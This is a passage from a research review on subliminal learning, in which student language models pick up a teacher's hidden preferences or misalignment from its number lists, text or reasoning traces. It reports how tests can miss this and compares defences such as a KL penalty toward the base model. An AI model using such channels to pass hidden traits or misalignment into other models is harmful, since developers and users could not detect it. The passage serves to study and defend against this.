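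Whether a student shows a trait can depend as much on how it was trained as on how it is tested. Llama 3 students normally acquire very little from number lists, but Hu and colleagues made them acquire the preference by adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt in training and testing, or by training only the table that turns tokens into vectors. So finding no trait in one student doesn't show that the dataset is safe for training another.

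The result of a test can depend on when it is run, too. Yanagisawa and colleagues measured preferences throughout training and saw some rise sharply and fall again before the end. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found that a student may take up a trait related to its teacher's more strongly than the teacher's trait itself, so a test should also cover related traits.

Training a student on a neutral teacher's traces shows which changes come from training in general, and these can be large. Before any training, Qwen2.5-3B named the dog as its favourite animal with a probability of 19.9%. This fell to 11.0% after training on a neutral teacher's mathematics traces, and to 2.1% after training on a dog-loving teacher's traces. Half of the drop to 2.1% therefore came from training in general. The other half was an effect of the dog-loving teacher, but opposite to the teacher's preference,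 so a check that looked only for increases would have missed it. Across models and animals, the preferences that were strongest at the start changed most under neutral training.

This check requires a neutral teacher, which is hard to find. An experimenter can create one by leaving out the sentence about dogs, but a developer who doesn't know the trait can't be sure which teacher lacks it. An earlier version of the same teacher may be the best substitute, but comparing against it would reveal only traits that arose since.

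### Changing the student, the text or the loss

**Another base model.** Tang's students acquired far less of a preference from number lists when they didn't share the teacher's model. Blank and colleagues attribute such differences to the parts of a trait's direction that are specific to one model. Using a different base model protects less when students train on everyday text, and it doesn't prevent them from picking up visible habits. The Qwen student, for example, copied Kimi K3's style in chemistry.

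A model that paraphrases text to remove hidden patterns can add its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased unrelated text, and two judges and a keyword filter checked the results. Of the five preferences tested, students still acquired two strongly and two weakly. The teacher and the students were all GPT-4.1 nano, so this experiment doesn't show what a paraphraser from another model family would pass on.

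Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried paraphrasing as a defence, with unreliable results, but they reworded the instructions in the prompts, not the traces. The best evidence for rewriting traces comes from Yan's experiment, where an editor removed lazy habits from the traces and so limited the rise in harmful answers to 1.8 points. Those habits are visible to a reader. A study in which a neutral model from another family rewrote a biased teacher's traces would be better evidence on whether rewriting also removes what a reader can't see.

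**Staying close to the base model.** The most effective defence in Yanagisawa's comparison was to add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_s).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model. The weight $\lambda(t)$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. This cut the average rise in the teacher's preference from 3.32 to 0.85 points, while the gain in mathematics accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points.

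The timing of the penalty was important, as a test with a visible habit shows. GPT-4.1 nano solved mathematics problems in French, and Qwen2.5-1.5B learned from its traces. The researchers then asked the student questions in English:

| Penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Full in the first pass, then falling | 5.5% | 51.8% |
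| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

A penalty added late has to undo a habit the student has already learned, and it reduces the student's skill more than an early one does. Even with the early penalty, Gemma's preference for wolves rose by 20 points, and Llama 3 8B lost 7 points of accuracy. The researchers couldn't reliably pass on misalignment in these models, so they don't know whether the penalty would stop it. A student kept close to its base model also keeps that model's faults.

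Training Askin's Llama students to match an aligned teacher's probabilities removed nearly all of their misalignment, whereas filtering the text during on-policy distillation had barely reduced it. This is the largest effect of any measure covered here, but the method would also pass on the aligned teacher's other traits, including any that its developer hasn't noticed.
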